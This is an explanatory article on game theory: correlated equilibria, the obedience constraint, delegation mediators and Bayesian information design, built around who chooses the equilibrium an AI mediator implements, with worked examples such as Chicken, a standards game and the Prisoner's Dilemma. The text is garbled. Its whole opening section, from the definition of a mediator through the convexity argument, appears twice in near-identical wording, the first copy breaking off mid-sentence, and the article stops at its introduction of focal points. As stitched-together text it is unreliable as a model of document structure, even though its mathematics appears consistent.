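# Who chooses which correlated equilibrium a shared AI mediator implements

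## What a mediator does and why it has many equilibria to choose from

In game theory, a mediator is a third party, human or machine, that recommends actions to people whose interests partly conflict, or acts on their behalf. A traffic light is a simple mediator, and an AI system that gives strategic advice to several rival firms at once is a more complex one. The people and organisations a mediator advises or acts for are its principals. A mediator can often bring its principals to an outcome that none of them would gain by abandoning alone. Most games have many such outcomes, which split the gains differently. The selection rule is the criterion that picks one of them, and the designer is whoever sets that rule. For an AI system, the designer is normally the company that builds it.

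### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy can be a single action or a private lottery over actions.

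Two drivers approach a crossing on perpendicular roads and cannot see each other. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) introduces the subject with this example. Each driver would like to go while the other waits, and the worst result is that both go. The payoffs below have this structure and come from a version of Chicken that Duffy and Feltovich (2010) ran in a laboratory, with other names for the actions, in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*. Driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

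| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 waits** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and gets 9 while the other waits and gets 3. In the third, each driver independently goes with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 5.4, so they collide 16 per cent of the time.

The definition doesn't specify how the drivers would arrive at any particular one of these. A player has reason to play her part in an equilibrium only if she expects the other player to play his, and he has reason to do so only if he expects her to play hers. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the mathematician Robert Aumann thought many people would find this circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", and even more perplexing when a game has several equilibria.

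### Correlated equilibrium and the obedience constraint

Suppose the city puts a traffic light at the crossing. Half the time it shows green to driver 1 and red to driver 2, and half the time the reverse. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green, and so gets 3 by waiting and 0 by going. A driver who sees green gets 9 by going and 7 by waiting. Both do best to follow the light even with no police nearby, and each expects a payoff of 6, compared with 5.4 without the light.

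The light works because it ties the two drivers' actions together, which private lotteries cannot do. Aumann introduced the idea to game theory in 1974. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes one of his first examples, a two-player game with three actions for each player, in which the best Nash equilibrium gives both about 4.67. A device picks one of three letters, A, B or C, with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the letter was A, and player 2 learns only whether it was C. If both respond suitably to this information, each expects a payoff of 5. No Nash equilibrium of the game, and no public lottery over its Nash equilibria, gives both players that much.

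The modern definition drops the letters and has the mediator name the actions directly. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which a mediator draws recommendations that each player does best to follow if the others follow theirs. The mediator draws a joint action and gives each player only that player's own part. In symbols, a distribution μ is a correlated equilibrium if

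$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\,\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the mediator might recommend to $i$, and every alternative $a_i'$ that $i$ might take instead. This inequality is the obedience constraint. The symbol $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions that the mediator recommends to everybody except $i$, and $\mu(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the probability that it draws that combination. The function $u_i$ gives $i$'s payoff. The bracket is therefore what player $i$ gains by obeying rather than switching to $a_i'$, given one particular set of recommendations to the others, and the sum weighs that gain by how likely each set is.

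The formula accounts for what a player learns from hearing a recommendation, beyond knowing the distribution μ. Dividing the whole sum by the probability that the mediator recommends $a_i$ turns the weights into player $i$'s beliefs about the others after hearing $a_i$. This probability is positive, so the sign of the sum stays the same. Aumann proves the equivalence this way.

The same idea is also called "obedience" in harder settings. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), players first report private information to the mediator, and obedience means that a player who has reported truthfully cannot gain by departing from the recommendation. Truthful reporting is a further requirement. In the games in this section, everybody knows all the payoffs, so obedience is enough.

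The constraint rests on two assumptions. The first is that the players know μ. Aumann derived correlated equilibrium without a mediator, by assuming that players share the same prior beliefs and maximise their expected payoffs. As Duffy and Feltovich report, the economist Faruk Gul objected in 1988 that nobody had shown where the shared beliefs would come from. A mediator meets this objection only if it publishes its distribution, so that everyone can work from the same numbers.

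The other assumption is that the remaining players obey. If they don't, a player may have no reason to obey either. Duffy and Feltovich note that alongside the obedient equilibrium there are always "babbling" equilibria, in which all the players ignore the mediator and play some Nash equilibrium of the original game. When the obedience constraint holds, following the advice is stable once the players do it, but they may not start.

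### Checking the constraint on Chicken

A mediator can do better at the crossing than the traffic light. Suppose it recommends with probability 3/7 that both drivers wait, with probability 2/7 that driver 1 goes and driver 2 waits, and with probability 2/7 that driver 2 goes and driver 1 waits. It never recommends that both go.

A driver who hears "go" knows that the other driver has heard "wait". Going gives her 9 and waiting gives her 7, so she goes. A driver hears "wait" with probability 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7, and in three fifths of those cases the other driver has also been told to wait. If she waits, she expects 7 × 3/5 + 3 × 2/5 = 5.4. If she goes instead, she expects 9 × 3/5 + 0 × 2/5 = 5.4. She gains nothing by disobeying, so the constraint holds with equality.

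Averaged over all the recommendations, each driver expects 7 × 3/7 + 9 × 2/7 + 3 × 2/7 = 45/7, or about 6.43, compared with 6 under the traffic light. Duffy and Feltovich calculate that 6.43 is the highest payoff that any correlated equilibrium of this game can give to both players equally. The limit comes from the tie in the last paragraph. If the mediator put any more weight on both waiting, a driver told to wait would expect more from going than from waiting, so she would go.

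Duffy and Feltovich built one distribution to show this failure. Both players are told to wait 80 per cent of the time, and each of the two outcomes in which only one goes has a 10 per cent chance. If both obeyed, each would get 6.8 on average. But a player told to wait has an 8/9 chance of facing someone who was also told to wait. If the other player obeys, she expects 8 from going and about 6.56 from waiting. She therefore gains by disobeying, so this more generous advice is not an equilibrium.

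The extra gain over the traffic light depends on each driver seeing only their own recommendation. Suppose the mediator of the 3/7 scheme shows both recommendations to both drivers. Whenever it draws "wait, wait", each driver sees that the other has been told to wait and can get 9 instead of 7 by going. With private recommendations, a driver told to wait does so because there is a 2/5 chance that the other has been told to go. A public mediator can therefore recommend only joint actions that are Nash equilibria, and in this game the best equal payoff from a lottery over those is 6. The traffic light works just as well when everyone can see it, because both outcomes it alternates between are Nash equilibria.

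### Why there are usually infinitely many

For Chicken the obedience constraint comes down to four inequalities. Write P(go, wait) for the probability that the mediator recommends going to driver 1 and waiting to driver 2, and likewise for the other pairs. Then Duffy and Feltovich get:

- 2 × P(go, wait) ≥ 3 × P(go, go)
- 3 × P(wait, go) ≥ 2 × P(wait, wait)
- 2 × P(wait, go) ≥ 3 × P(go, go)
- 3 × P(go, wait) ≥ 2 × P(wait, wait)

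All of these constraints are linear, meaning the probabilities are multiplied by fixed numbers and never by each other. The same is true in every finite game, because μ enters the general formula only as a weight. So if two distributions satisfy the constraints, any weighted average of them does too, such as the one that gives the first a weight of 1/3 and the second a weight of 2/3. The correlated equilibria therefore form a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its members, so a game with two correlated equilibria has infinitely many.

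Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, the special case in which the recommendations are independent of each other. So a game with two or more Nash equilibria always has a continuum of correlated ones. In three games of this type, Anufriev and colleagues calculated that the correlated equilibria take up between 12 and 17 per cent of the space of all possible distributions. Linearity also makes the set easier to compute than the Nash equilibria. Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy, in *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, repeat a remark attributed to Roger Myerson that most intelligent species on other planets would have discovered correlated equilibrium before Nash equilibrium.

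Some correlated equilibria are much better for the players than others. In Chicken, the payoff pairs that a mediator can reach fill a four-sided region with corners at (3, 9), (9, 3), (6.43, 6.43) and (4.5, 4.5). At the last corner, the mediator recommends a collision a quarter of the time. The drivers still obey, because a driver told to go thinks it likely enough that the other is waiting, and a driver told to wait knows that the other was told to go. Each expects 4.5, which is less than the 5.4 they could expect with no mediator. Obedience is therefore a weak test of a mediator's advice, since it guarantees only that nobody gains by disobeying alone.

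Some games, however, have a single correlated equilibrium, so a mediator that only recommends actions has nothing to select. The Prisoner's Dilemma, discussed below, is one. Forges and Ray cite a more practical case, the economist Lang Liu's...

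## What a mediator does and why it has many equilibria to choose from

In game theory, a mediator is a third party, human or machine, that recommends actions to people or organisations whose interests partly conflict, or acts on their behalf. These people and organisations are its principals. A traffic light is a simple mediator, and an AI system that gives strategic advice to several rival firms is a more elaborate one. A mediator can often bring its principals to an outcome where none of them would gain by deviating alone. Most games have many such outcomes, which split the gains differently. The selection rule is the criterion that picks one, and the designer is whoever sets that rule. For an AI system, the designer is normally the company that builds it.

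### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player wants an outcome. The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy can be a single action or a private lottery over actions.

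*(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) introduces the subject with two drivers who approach a crossing on perpendicular roads and cannot see each other. Each would like to go while the other waits, and the worst result is that both go. The payoffs below have this structure and come from a version of Chicken that *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) used in a laboratory experiment, with other names for the actions. Driver 1's payoff is listed first in each cell.

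| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 waits | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Driver 1 goes | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and gets 9 while the other waits and gets 3. In the third, each driver independently goes with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 5.4, and they collide 16 per cent of the time.

The definition doesn't explain how the drivers would arrive at any particular one of these equilibria. A player has reason to play her part in an equilibrium only if she expects the other player to play his, and he has reason to do so only if he expects her to play hers. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the mathematician Robert Aumann thought many people would find this circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", and even more perplexing when a game has several equilibria.

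### Correlated equilibrium and the obedience constraint

Suppose the city puts a traffic light at the crossing. Half the time it shows green to driver 1 and red to driver 2, and half the time the reverse. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green, so she gets 3 by waiting and 0 by going. A driver who sees green gets 9 by going and 7 by waiting. Both do best to follow the light even with no police officer nearby, and each expects a payoff of 6, compared with 5.4 without the light.

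The light works because it correlates the two drivers' actions, which private lotteries cannot do. Aumann introduced the idea to game theory in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, describe one of his first examples, a game with three actions for each player in which the best Nash equilibrium gives each about 4.67. A device picks one of three letters, A, B or C, with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the letter was A, and player 2 learns only whether it was C. If both respond suitably to what they learn, each has an expected payoff of 5, which is more than any Nash equilibrium, or any public lottery over Nash equilibria, can give both players.

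The modern definition drops the letters and has the mediator name the actions directly. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which a mediator draws recommendations that each player does best to follow if the others follow theirs. The mediator draws a joint action and gives each player only that player's own part. In symbols, a distribution $\mu$ is a correlated equilibrium if

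$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\,\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the mediator might recommend to $i$, and every alternative $a_i'$ that $i$ might take instead. This inequality is the obedience constraint. The symbol $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions that the mediator recommends to everybody except $i$, and $\mu(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the probability that it draws that combination. The function $u_i$ gives $i$'s payoff. The bracket is therefore what player $i$ gains by obeying rather than switching to $a_i'$, given one particular set of recommendations to the others, and the sum weighs that gain by how likely each set is.

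The formula accounts for what a player learns from a recommendation beyond the distribution $\mu$. Dividing the sum by the probability that the mediator recommends $a_i$ turns the weights into player $i$'s beliefs about the others after hearing $a_i$. This probability is positive, so the division doesn't change the sign of the sum. Aumann proves the equivalence this way.

The term "obedience" is still used, including in harder settings where players have private information. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), players first report this information to the mediator, and obedience means that a player who has reported truthfully cannot gain by departing from the recommendation. Truthful reporting is also required. At the crossing, everybody knows all the payoffs, so obedience is enough.

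The constraint rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the players know $\mu$. Aumann derived correlated equilibrium without a mediator, from players who share the same prior beliefs and all maximise their expected payoffs. According to Duffy and Feltovich, Gul objected in 1988 that such shared beliefs are hard to justify. A mediator partly answers this objection if it publishes its distribution, since everyone can then work from the same numbers, but not if it keeps the distribution secret.

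The other assumption is that the remaining players obey. If they don't, a player may have no reason to obey either. Duffy and Feltovich note that alongside the obedient equilibrium there are always "babbling" equilibria, in which all the players ignore the mediator and play some Nash equilibrium of the original game. So the constraint shows that following the advice is stable once players do it, but not that they will start.

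### Checking the constraint on Chicken

A mediator at the crossing can do better than the traffic light. With probability 3/7 it recommends that both drivers wait, with probability 2/7 that driver 1 goes and driver 2 waits, and with probability 2/7 the reverse, so it never recommends that both go.

A driver who hears "go" knows that the other has heard "wait". Going gives her 9 and waiting gives her 7, so she goes. A driver hears "wait" with probability 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7, and in three fifths of those cases the other has heard "wait" too. If she waits, she expects 7 × 3/5 + 3 × 2/5 = 5.4. If she goes, she expects 9 × 3/5 + 0 × 2/5 = 5.4. She gains nothing by disobeying, so the constraint holds with equality.

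Averaged over all the recommendations, each driver expects 7 × 3/7 + 9 × 2/7 + 3 × 2/7 = 45/7, or about 6.43, compared with 6 under the traffic light. Duffy and Feltovich calculate that 6.43 is the highest payoff that any correlated equilibrium of this game can give both players equally. The limit arises because a driver told to wait already expects the same payoff from waiting as from going, as just computed. If the mediator told both drivers to wait with any higher probability, a driver told to wait would think the other more likely to be waiting too, and she would go.

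Duffy and Feltovich built one distribution that fails in this way. Both players wait 80 per cent of the time, and each of the two outcomes in which only one goes has a 10 per cent chance. If both obeyed, each would get 6.8 on average. But a player who hears "wait" believes with probability 8/9 that the other is waiting. Going would then give her 8 and waiting about 6.56, so the more generous advice is not an equilibrium.

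The extra gain over the traffic light depends on keeping each driver's recommendation private. Under the 3/7 scheme, a driver told to wait does so because there is a 2/5 chance that the other driver has been told to go. If the mediator showed both recommendations to both drivers, then whenever it drew "wait, wait", each would see that the other had been told to wait and could get 9 instead of 7 by going. A public mediator can therefore recommend only joint actions that are Nash equilibria, or announce a lottery over them, and in this game the best equal payoff from such a lottery is 6. An ordinary traffic light works just as well in public because it alternates between two outcomes that are each a Nash equilibrium.

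### Why there are usually infinitely many

For Chicken the obedience constraint comes down to four inequalities. Write P(go, wait) for the probability that the mediator recommends going to driver 1 and waiting to driver 2, and likewise for the other pairs. Then:

- 2 × P(go, wait) ≥ 3 × P(go, go)
- 3 × P(wait, go) ≥ 2 × P(wait, wait)
- 2 × P(wait, go) ≥ 3 × P(go, go)
- 3 × P(go, wait) ≥ 2 × P(wait, wait)

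All of these constraints are linear, meaning that the probabilities are multiplied by fixed numbers and never by each other. The same holds in every finite game, because $\mu$ enters the general formula only as a weight. If two distributions satisfy the constraints, so does any weighted average of them, such as one that uses the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The correlated equilibria therefore form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. A game with two correlated equilibria must then have infinitely many.

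Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, the special case in which the recommendations are independent of each other. So a game with two or more Nash equilibria always has a continuum of correlated ones. Anufriev and colleagues calculated that in three such games, the correlated equilibria take up between 12 and 17 per cent of the space of all possible distributions. Because the constraints that define correlated equilibria are linear, the set is also easier to compute than the Nash equilibria. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy repeat a remark attributed to the economist Roger Myerson that on most planets with intelligent life, the inhabitants would have discovered correlated equilibrium before Nash equilibrium.

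Some correlated equilibria are much better for the players than others. In Chicken, the payoff pairs that a mediator can reach fill a four-sided region with corners at (3, 9), (9, 3), (6.43, 6.43) and (4.5, 4.5). At the last corner, the mediator recommends a collision a quarter of the time, yet obeying is still each driver's best reply. Both drivers end up with less than the 5.4 they could expect from the mixed Nash equilibrium without a mediator. A mediator can therefore make everyone worse off even though nobody gains by disobeying alone.

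Some games have only one correlated equilibrium, so a mediator that only makes recommendations has nothing to select. Forges and Ray cite Liu's 1996 result on an oligopoly in which firms choose quantities, demand is linear and each firm's unit cost is constant. The only correlated equilibrium there is the Nash equilibrium, so a shared mediator that could only make private recommendations could not change the market outcome. Neyman extended the result to a wider class of games in 1997.

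### The standards game

Firms A and B must each adopt one of two technical standards, X or Y, and their products work together only if the standards match. Both firms want to match, but A strongly prefers to match on X, while B somewhat prefers Y.

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts X | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts Y | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

This game is a Battle of the Sexes. Both matches are Nash equilibria, and there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which A adopts X with probability 2/3 and B adopts X with probability 3/13. The mixed equilibrium is poor for both players, since their standards fail to match in 59 per cent of cases, and A expects about 2.31 and B about 1.33. Arifovic and colleagues report that laboratory subjects in games like this one generally end up at the mixed equilibrium when the experimenter pairs them at random and gives them no signal.

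Suppose both firms consult the same mediator, which announces X to both with probability p and Y to both otherwise. Each firm knows that the other has heard the same announcement and expects it to follow. If A hears X, it gets 10 from adopting X and 0 from adopting Y. If it hears Y, it gets 3 from adopting Y and 0 from adopting X. B gets 2 from following an announcement of X, 4 from following an announcement of Y, and 0 from deviating from either. These payoffs don't depend on p, so every p from 0 to 1 gives a correlated equilibrium. Since both firms hear the same thing, the mediator can make its announcement in public.

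A's expected payoff is 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p, and B's is 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p.

| p | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 8.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |

Each firm does better at every p in the table than in the mixed equilibrium, so both have reason to welcome the mediator whatever its p. They disagree about which p it should have, because raising p by 0.1 increases A's payoff by 0.7 and reduces B's by 0.2. Requiring efficiency doesn't settle the disagreement, since all of these outcomes are efficient, meaning that neither firm can do better without the other doing worse.

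For a single pair of firms, p is the probability that they end up on X, and for an AI system that advises thousands of pairs in the same position, it is also roughly the share of pairs that do. Any mediator that always gets the firms to match has some p, even if nobody chose it deliberately. For example, a system that always recommends whichever standard came first in its documentation has a p of 0 or 1.

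### Mediators that act for their principals

The mediator described so far only gives advice. A delegation mediator instead plays for the players who hand it their move. It cannot force anyone to use it, but it can make its action depend on who has delegated, and players can rely on it to act as announced. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) developed the theory of such mediators.

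The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* uses a version in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. A mediator that only recommends actions cannot get these players to cooperate, because a player told to cooperate gets 6 rather than 4 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Any distribution that ever recommends cooperation therefore violates the obedience constraint, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect.

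People seem to find this hard to accept when they design the advice themselves. Anufriev and colleagues had 100 undergraduates write recommendation schemes for rational robot players. Students earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation, and earned more the better the worse-off robot did. Within five attempts, 79 per cent found the best scheme for a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, and 37 per cent found the best scheme for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is always to recommend defection to both robots. Many of the others kept recommending cooperation, even though the robots would never follow that advice.

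Tennenholtz's delegation mediator offers the following terms. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Each player now has three options:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Against a player who delegates, delegating gives 4, defecting 1 and cooperating 0. Against a player who acts alone, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating and sometimes does better, and when both delegate, they cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 from either defecting or delegating.

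*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) notes that any correlated equilibrium can also serve as the plan of a delegation mediator, but some delegation plans are not correlated equilibria. In one example, n jobs choose between two machines. The left machine always costs a job slightly more than 1. The right machine costs nothing unless all n jobs are on it, in which case it costs each of them 1. The right machine costs every job less whatever the others do, so all n choose it, even if a mediator recommends otherwise, and the total cost is n. A delegation mediator sends one job, picked at random, to the left machine, which reduces the total to slightly more than 1. If any job refuses to delegate, the mediator puts all the others on the right machine, so the refuser's cost is at least 1 on either machine.

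Davis and colleagues show, however, that when jobs differ in size and the machines' costs can rise in any pattern, the best delegation mediator does no better in the worst case than the best Nash equilibrium. Recent work with AI agents still uses delegation mediators. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, includes a mediator that counts how many players have delegated and plays the same action for all of them, according to a schedule fixed in advance.

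Where delegation works, it adds to the outcomes somebody has to choose from. Under recommendations alone, the Prisoner's Dilemma had one equilibrium. With Tennenholtz's payoffs, a delegation mediator could cooperate for both players with probability 1 − q, and defect for the first while cooperating for the second with probability q. The first player then expects 4 + 2q and the second 4 − 4q. The second player would get 1 by not delegating, so delegating remains a best reply for any q up to 3/4. In the standards game, recommendations alone already support every p, so somebody has to choose even without delegation.

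At the crossing, an even split between the two roads seems the obvious choice for the city, because the drivers' positions are interchangeable and the split treats them equally without wasting anything. Anufriev and colleagues used only symmetric games in their experiment, and in such games the fair scheme is also the efficient one. A and B, however, are not interchangeable, since A would gain 7 from X and B would lose 2. The obedience constraint holds at both p = 0 and p = 1, so somebody has to set p on other grounds. That raises the question of who should set it and what gives them the right.

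## The view that choosing the equilibrium is power over the parties

Whoever sets p in the standards game can move A's expected payoff by 7 and B's by 2, and neither firm gains by disobeying at any setting. One view holds that this is power in the ordinary sense, because the designer decides how much each party gets, neither party can do better by acting alone, and the designer never has to force anybody. The strength of this argument depends on how far the designer can move the payoffs, whether it has a motive to do so, and why the parties would follow its mediator and ignore other cues.

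### The range of payoffs in the standards game

The mediators considered so far in this game always get the firms to match. An obedient mediator doesn't have to. Write P(X, Y) for the probability that it recommends X to A and Y to B, and likewise for the other pairs. The obedience constraints are then:

- 10 × P(X, X) ≥ 3 × P(X, Y), so that A follows a recommendation of X
- 3 × P(Y, Y) ≥ 10 × P(Y, X), so that A follows a recommendation of Y
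- 2 × P(X, X) ≥ 4 × P(Y, X), so that B follows a recommendation of X
- 4 × P(Y, Y) ≥ 2 × P(X, Y), so that B follows a recommendation of Y

The distributions that satisfy all four conditions form a solid with flat faces and five corners. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so each firm's highest and lowest payoffs occur at corners.

| Corner | P(X, X) | P(X, Y) | P(Y, X) | P(Y, Y) | A expects | B expects |
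|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Always Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 6/39 | 20/39 | 3/39 | 10/39 | 2.31 | 1.33 |
| Mismatch only on (X, Y) | 3/18 | 10/18 | 0 | 5/18 | 2.50 | 1.44 |
| Mismatch only on (Y, X) | 6/19 | 0 | 3/19 | 10/19 | 4.74 | 2.74 |

Across all correlated equilibria, A's payoff ranges from 30/13 to 10, so its best is more than four times its worst. B's ranges from 4/3 to 4, a factor of three. Both firms do worst at the same corner, the mixed Nash equilibrium.

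No mediator can push either firm's expected payoff below what the firm can secure by itself. If A ignores all advice and adopts X with probability 3/13, it expects 30/13 whether B adopts X or Y. B can guarantee itself an expected 4/3 by adopting X with probability 2/3. The designer's power therefore covers only what the firms gain above these floors, but that is still most of what is at stake. Even a designer that insists on efficient outcomes can choose anything from 3 to 10 for A and from 2 to 4 for B.

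Suppose the payoffs are in millions of dollars. A would pay up to 7 million to move p from 0 to 1, and B would pay up to 2 million to prevent that. A designer willing to sell the choice of p could charge A anything between 2 and 7 million, although it built neither standard and makes none of the products.

### What delegation adds

A mediator can have more outcomes to choose from when it acts for its principals than when it only recommends actions. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Recommendations alone can again produce only mutual defection, so the designer has nothing to choose.

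Suppose instead that when both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both half the time, and otherwise defects for the first player and cooperates for the second. As in Tennenholtz's scheme, it defects for a player who delegates alone. The first player expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, and the second expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. If the second player withdraws, she faces a defector and gets at most 1, so she gains nothing. If the first player withdraws, the payoff falls from 2.5 to at most 1.

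All the surplus over mutual defection has gone to one side, and neither gains by withdrawing. The second player is exactly indifferent, but the designer can fix that with a small change. If the mediator lets the first player exploit her 49 per cent of the time instead of 50, she expects 1.02 and strictly prefers to delegate, while the first player still gets 2.49. The designer could equally have favoured her, or had both players cooperate every time, giving each 2. Delegation has widened each player's possible payoffs from 1 alone to anything between 1 and 2.5.

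The skewed terms also reduce the total payoff to 3.5, from the 4 that mutual cooperation would have produced. A designer that cared only about the first player would accept that loss.

The range widens because the mediator can punish a player who refuses to delegate, but it doesn't widen in every game. In the standards game, a mediator acting for A can push B's payoff no lower than 4/3, and one acting for B can push A's no lower than 30/13. Recommendations already reach those floors.

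### A designer with aims of its own

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have studied how a designer with her own interests would choose from such a range of outcomes. In *Information Design* (2019), the designer can commit to a rule for what to tell the players, but she cannot change the payoffs or force anyone to act. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016) splits her problem into two steps. She works out which outcomes some rule could bring about, then picks the one she likes best.

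The first step uses a wider version of correlated equilibrium, for cases where the payoffs depend on facts the players may not know. A decision rule σ gives the probability of recommending each joint action a, for every state of the world θ and every profile t of what the players privately know. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if each player, given her own information and her recommendation, does best to obey. When only one state is possible and nobody has private information, this reduces to the correlated equilibrium of the previous section. In the second step the designer chooses the obedient σ that maximises

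$$V(\sigma) = \sum_{a,t,\theta} v(a,\theta)\,\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta).$$

Here ψ(θ) is the probability of the state, π(t | θ) is the probability of the players' information in that state, and v is the designer's own payoff. The players' payoffs appear only in the constraints, where they determine what the players will accept. The designer chooses among the acceptable options according to v.

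In the standards game, a designer that earns a commission on A's sales picks p = 1. One that owns patents on Y picks p = 0. A third might sell converters to firms whose standards don't match. It wants the highest probability of mismatch at which neither firm gains by disobeying. That probability is 23/39, or 59 per cent, at the mixed Nash equilibrium, where both firms get their floor payoffs.

Bergemann and Morris's 2016 example has one player, a depositor whose bank is solvent or insolvent with equal probability. Staying with the bank pays y, between 0 and 1, if it is solvent and −1 if it isn't, and running pays 0. If y = 0.9, a depositor who knows nothing more expects −0.05 from staying, so he runs. A regulator who wants as few runs as possible commits to a test that always recommends staying when the bank is solvent and recommends it 90 per cent of the time when it is insolvent. A depositor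 who hears "stay" is then indifferent between staying and running, and obeys.

He now stays 95 per cent of the time and his expected payoff is 0, the same as with no advice. Full information would have given him 0.45. So the regulator has kept the whole value of the information for her own purpose without giving him any reason to ignore her.

The depositor's own knowledge limits this power. Suppose he has a private signal that is right with probability q, which the regulator can take into account. By Bergemann and Morris's formula, she can hold the probability of a run on an insolvent bank to 10 per cent when the signal is uninformative, but only to 43 per cent when q is 0.7 and to about 67 per cent when q is 0.825. Knowledge doesn't protect the firms in the standards game in this way, because both already know all the payoffs and the designer's latitude comes entirely from the number of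 equilibria.

As Bergemann and Morris acknowledge, the framework also lets the designer pick which equilibrium the players adopt once her rule is in place, a power that a real designer may lack. Others have studied the pessimistic case, in which the players settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her. This choice matters a great deal in the standards game, since the firms could respond to a mediator with p = 1 by ignoring it and both adopting Y.

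### Choosing the device and choosing the outcome

In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) address this gap for a designer who has a stake in the outcome. She chooses the communication device after learning her private information, and she may also have an action of her own. The device collects confidential reports and sends each player a private message. The players can lie to it and ignore its messages, but they cannot communicate outside it. Koessler and Skreta think this fits platforms, organisations and legal mediation, where one party controls the channel.

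Their main theorem characterizes the outcomes that can result. An outcome must be one that truthful and obedient players would sustain. It must also give the designer, whatever she has privately learned, at least what she would get in some equilibrium of the game with no device, under some consistent set of beliefs the other players might hold about her. The proof is short. The others may ignore whatever device she picks, so the threat of being ignored can keep her to an outcome she dislikes. But she can always choose a device that transmits nothing, so she must get at least what some equilibrium without a device would give her.

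With no private information, the condition is that the outcome is a correlated equilibrium and gives the designer at least her worst Nash payoff. This rules out some correlated equilibria. In one of Koessler and Skreta's examples, each player has four actions and the only Nash equilibrium gives both players 4. The game also has a correlated equilibrium that gives both players 3, which a designer who is one of the players would never have to accept.

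The condition rules out nothing in the standards game. Suppose A builds the mediator. A's worst Nash payoff is 30/13, which is also its lowest payoff in any correlated equilibrium, so every correlated equilibrium satisfies the condition. A can announce a mediator with p = 1 and still end up at (3, 4), because both firms expect each other to adopt Y regardless. The same holds if B builds it, so on this theory owning the mediator doesn't give anyone the power to choose the equilibrium.

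Private information can weaken the designer further. In another of Koessler and Skreta's examples, a promoter of a new technology advises three possible adopters. Only she knows which of two situations she is in, and their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The best device gives her a payoff of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, or 0.75 on average. Saying nothing gives her 0 in the first and 1 in the second, or 0.25 on average. She would commit to the device before learning her situation if she could. But once she knows she is in the second situation, she prefers silence, so the adopters cannot expect her to offer the device in both. The only payoffs she can credibly reach are those of silence. A designer that fixes its rule before it knows what it wants from a particular case therefore has more power than one that can adjust the rule afterwards.

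### Whoever makes one equilibrium salient

In this theory, owning the device does not by itself make the parties expect everybody to follow it. Thomas Schelling described where such expectations come from in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson's *Focal coordination and language in human evolution* restates the idea for games with several equilibria. A cue that draws everyone's attention to one equilibrium can make the players expect it, and that expectation gives each of them a reason to play it. Schelling called such an equilibrium a focal point.

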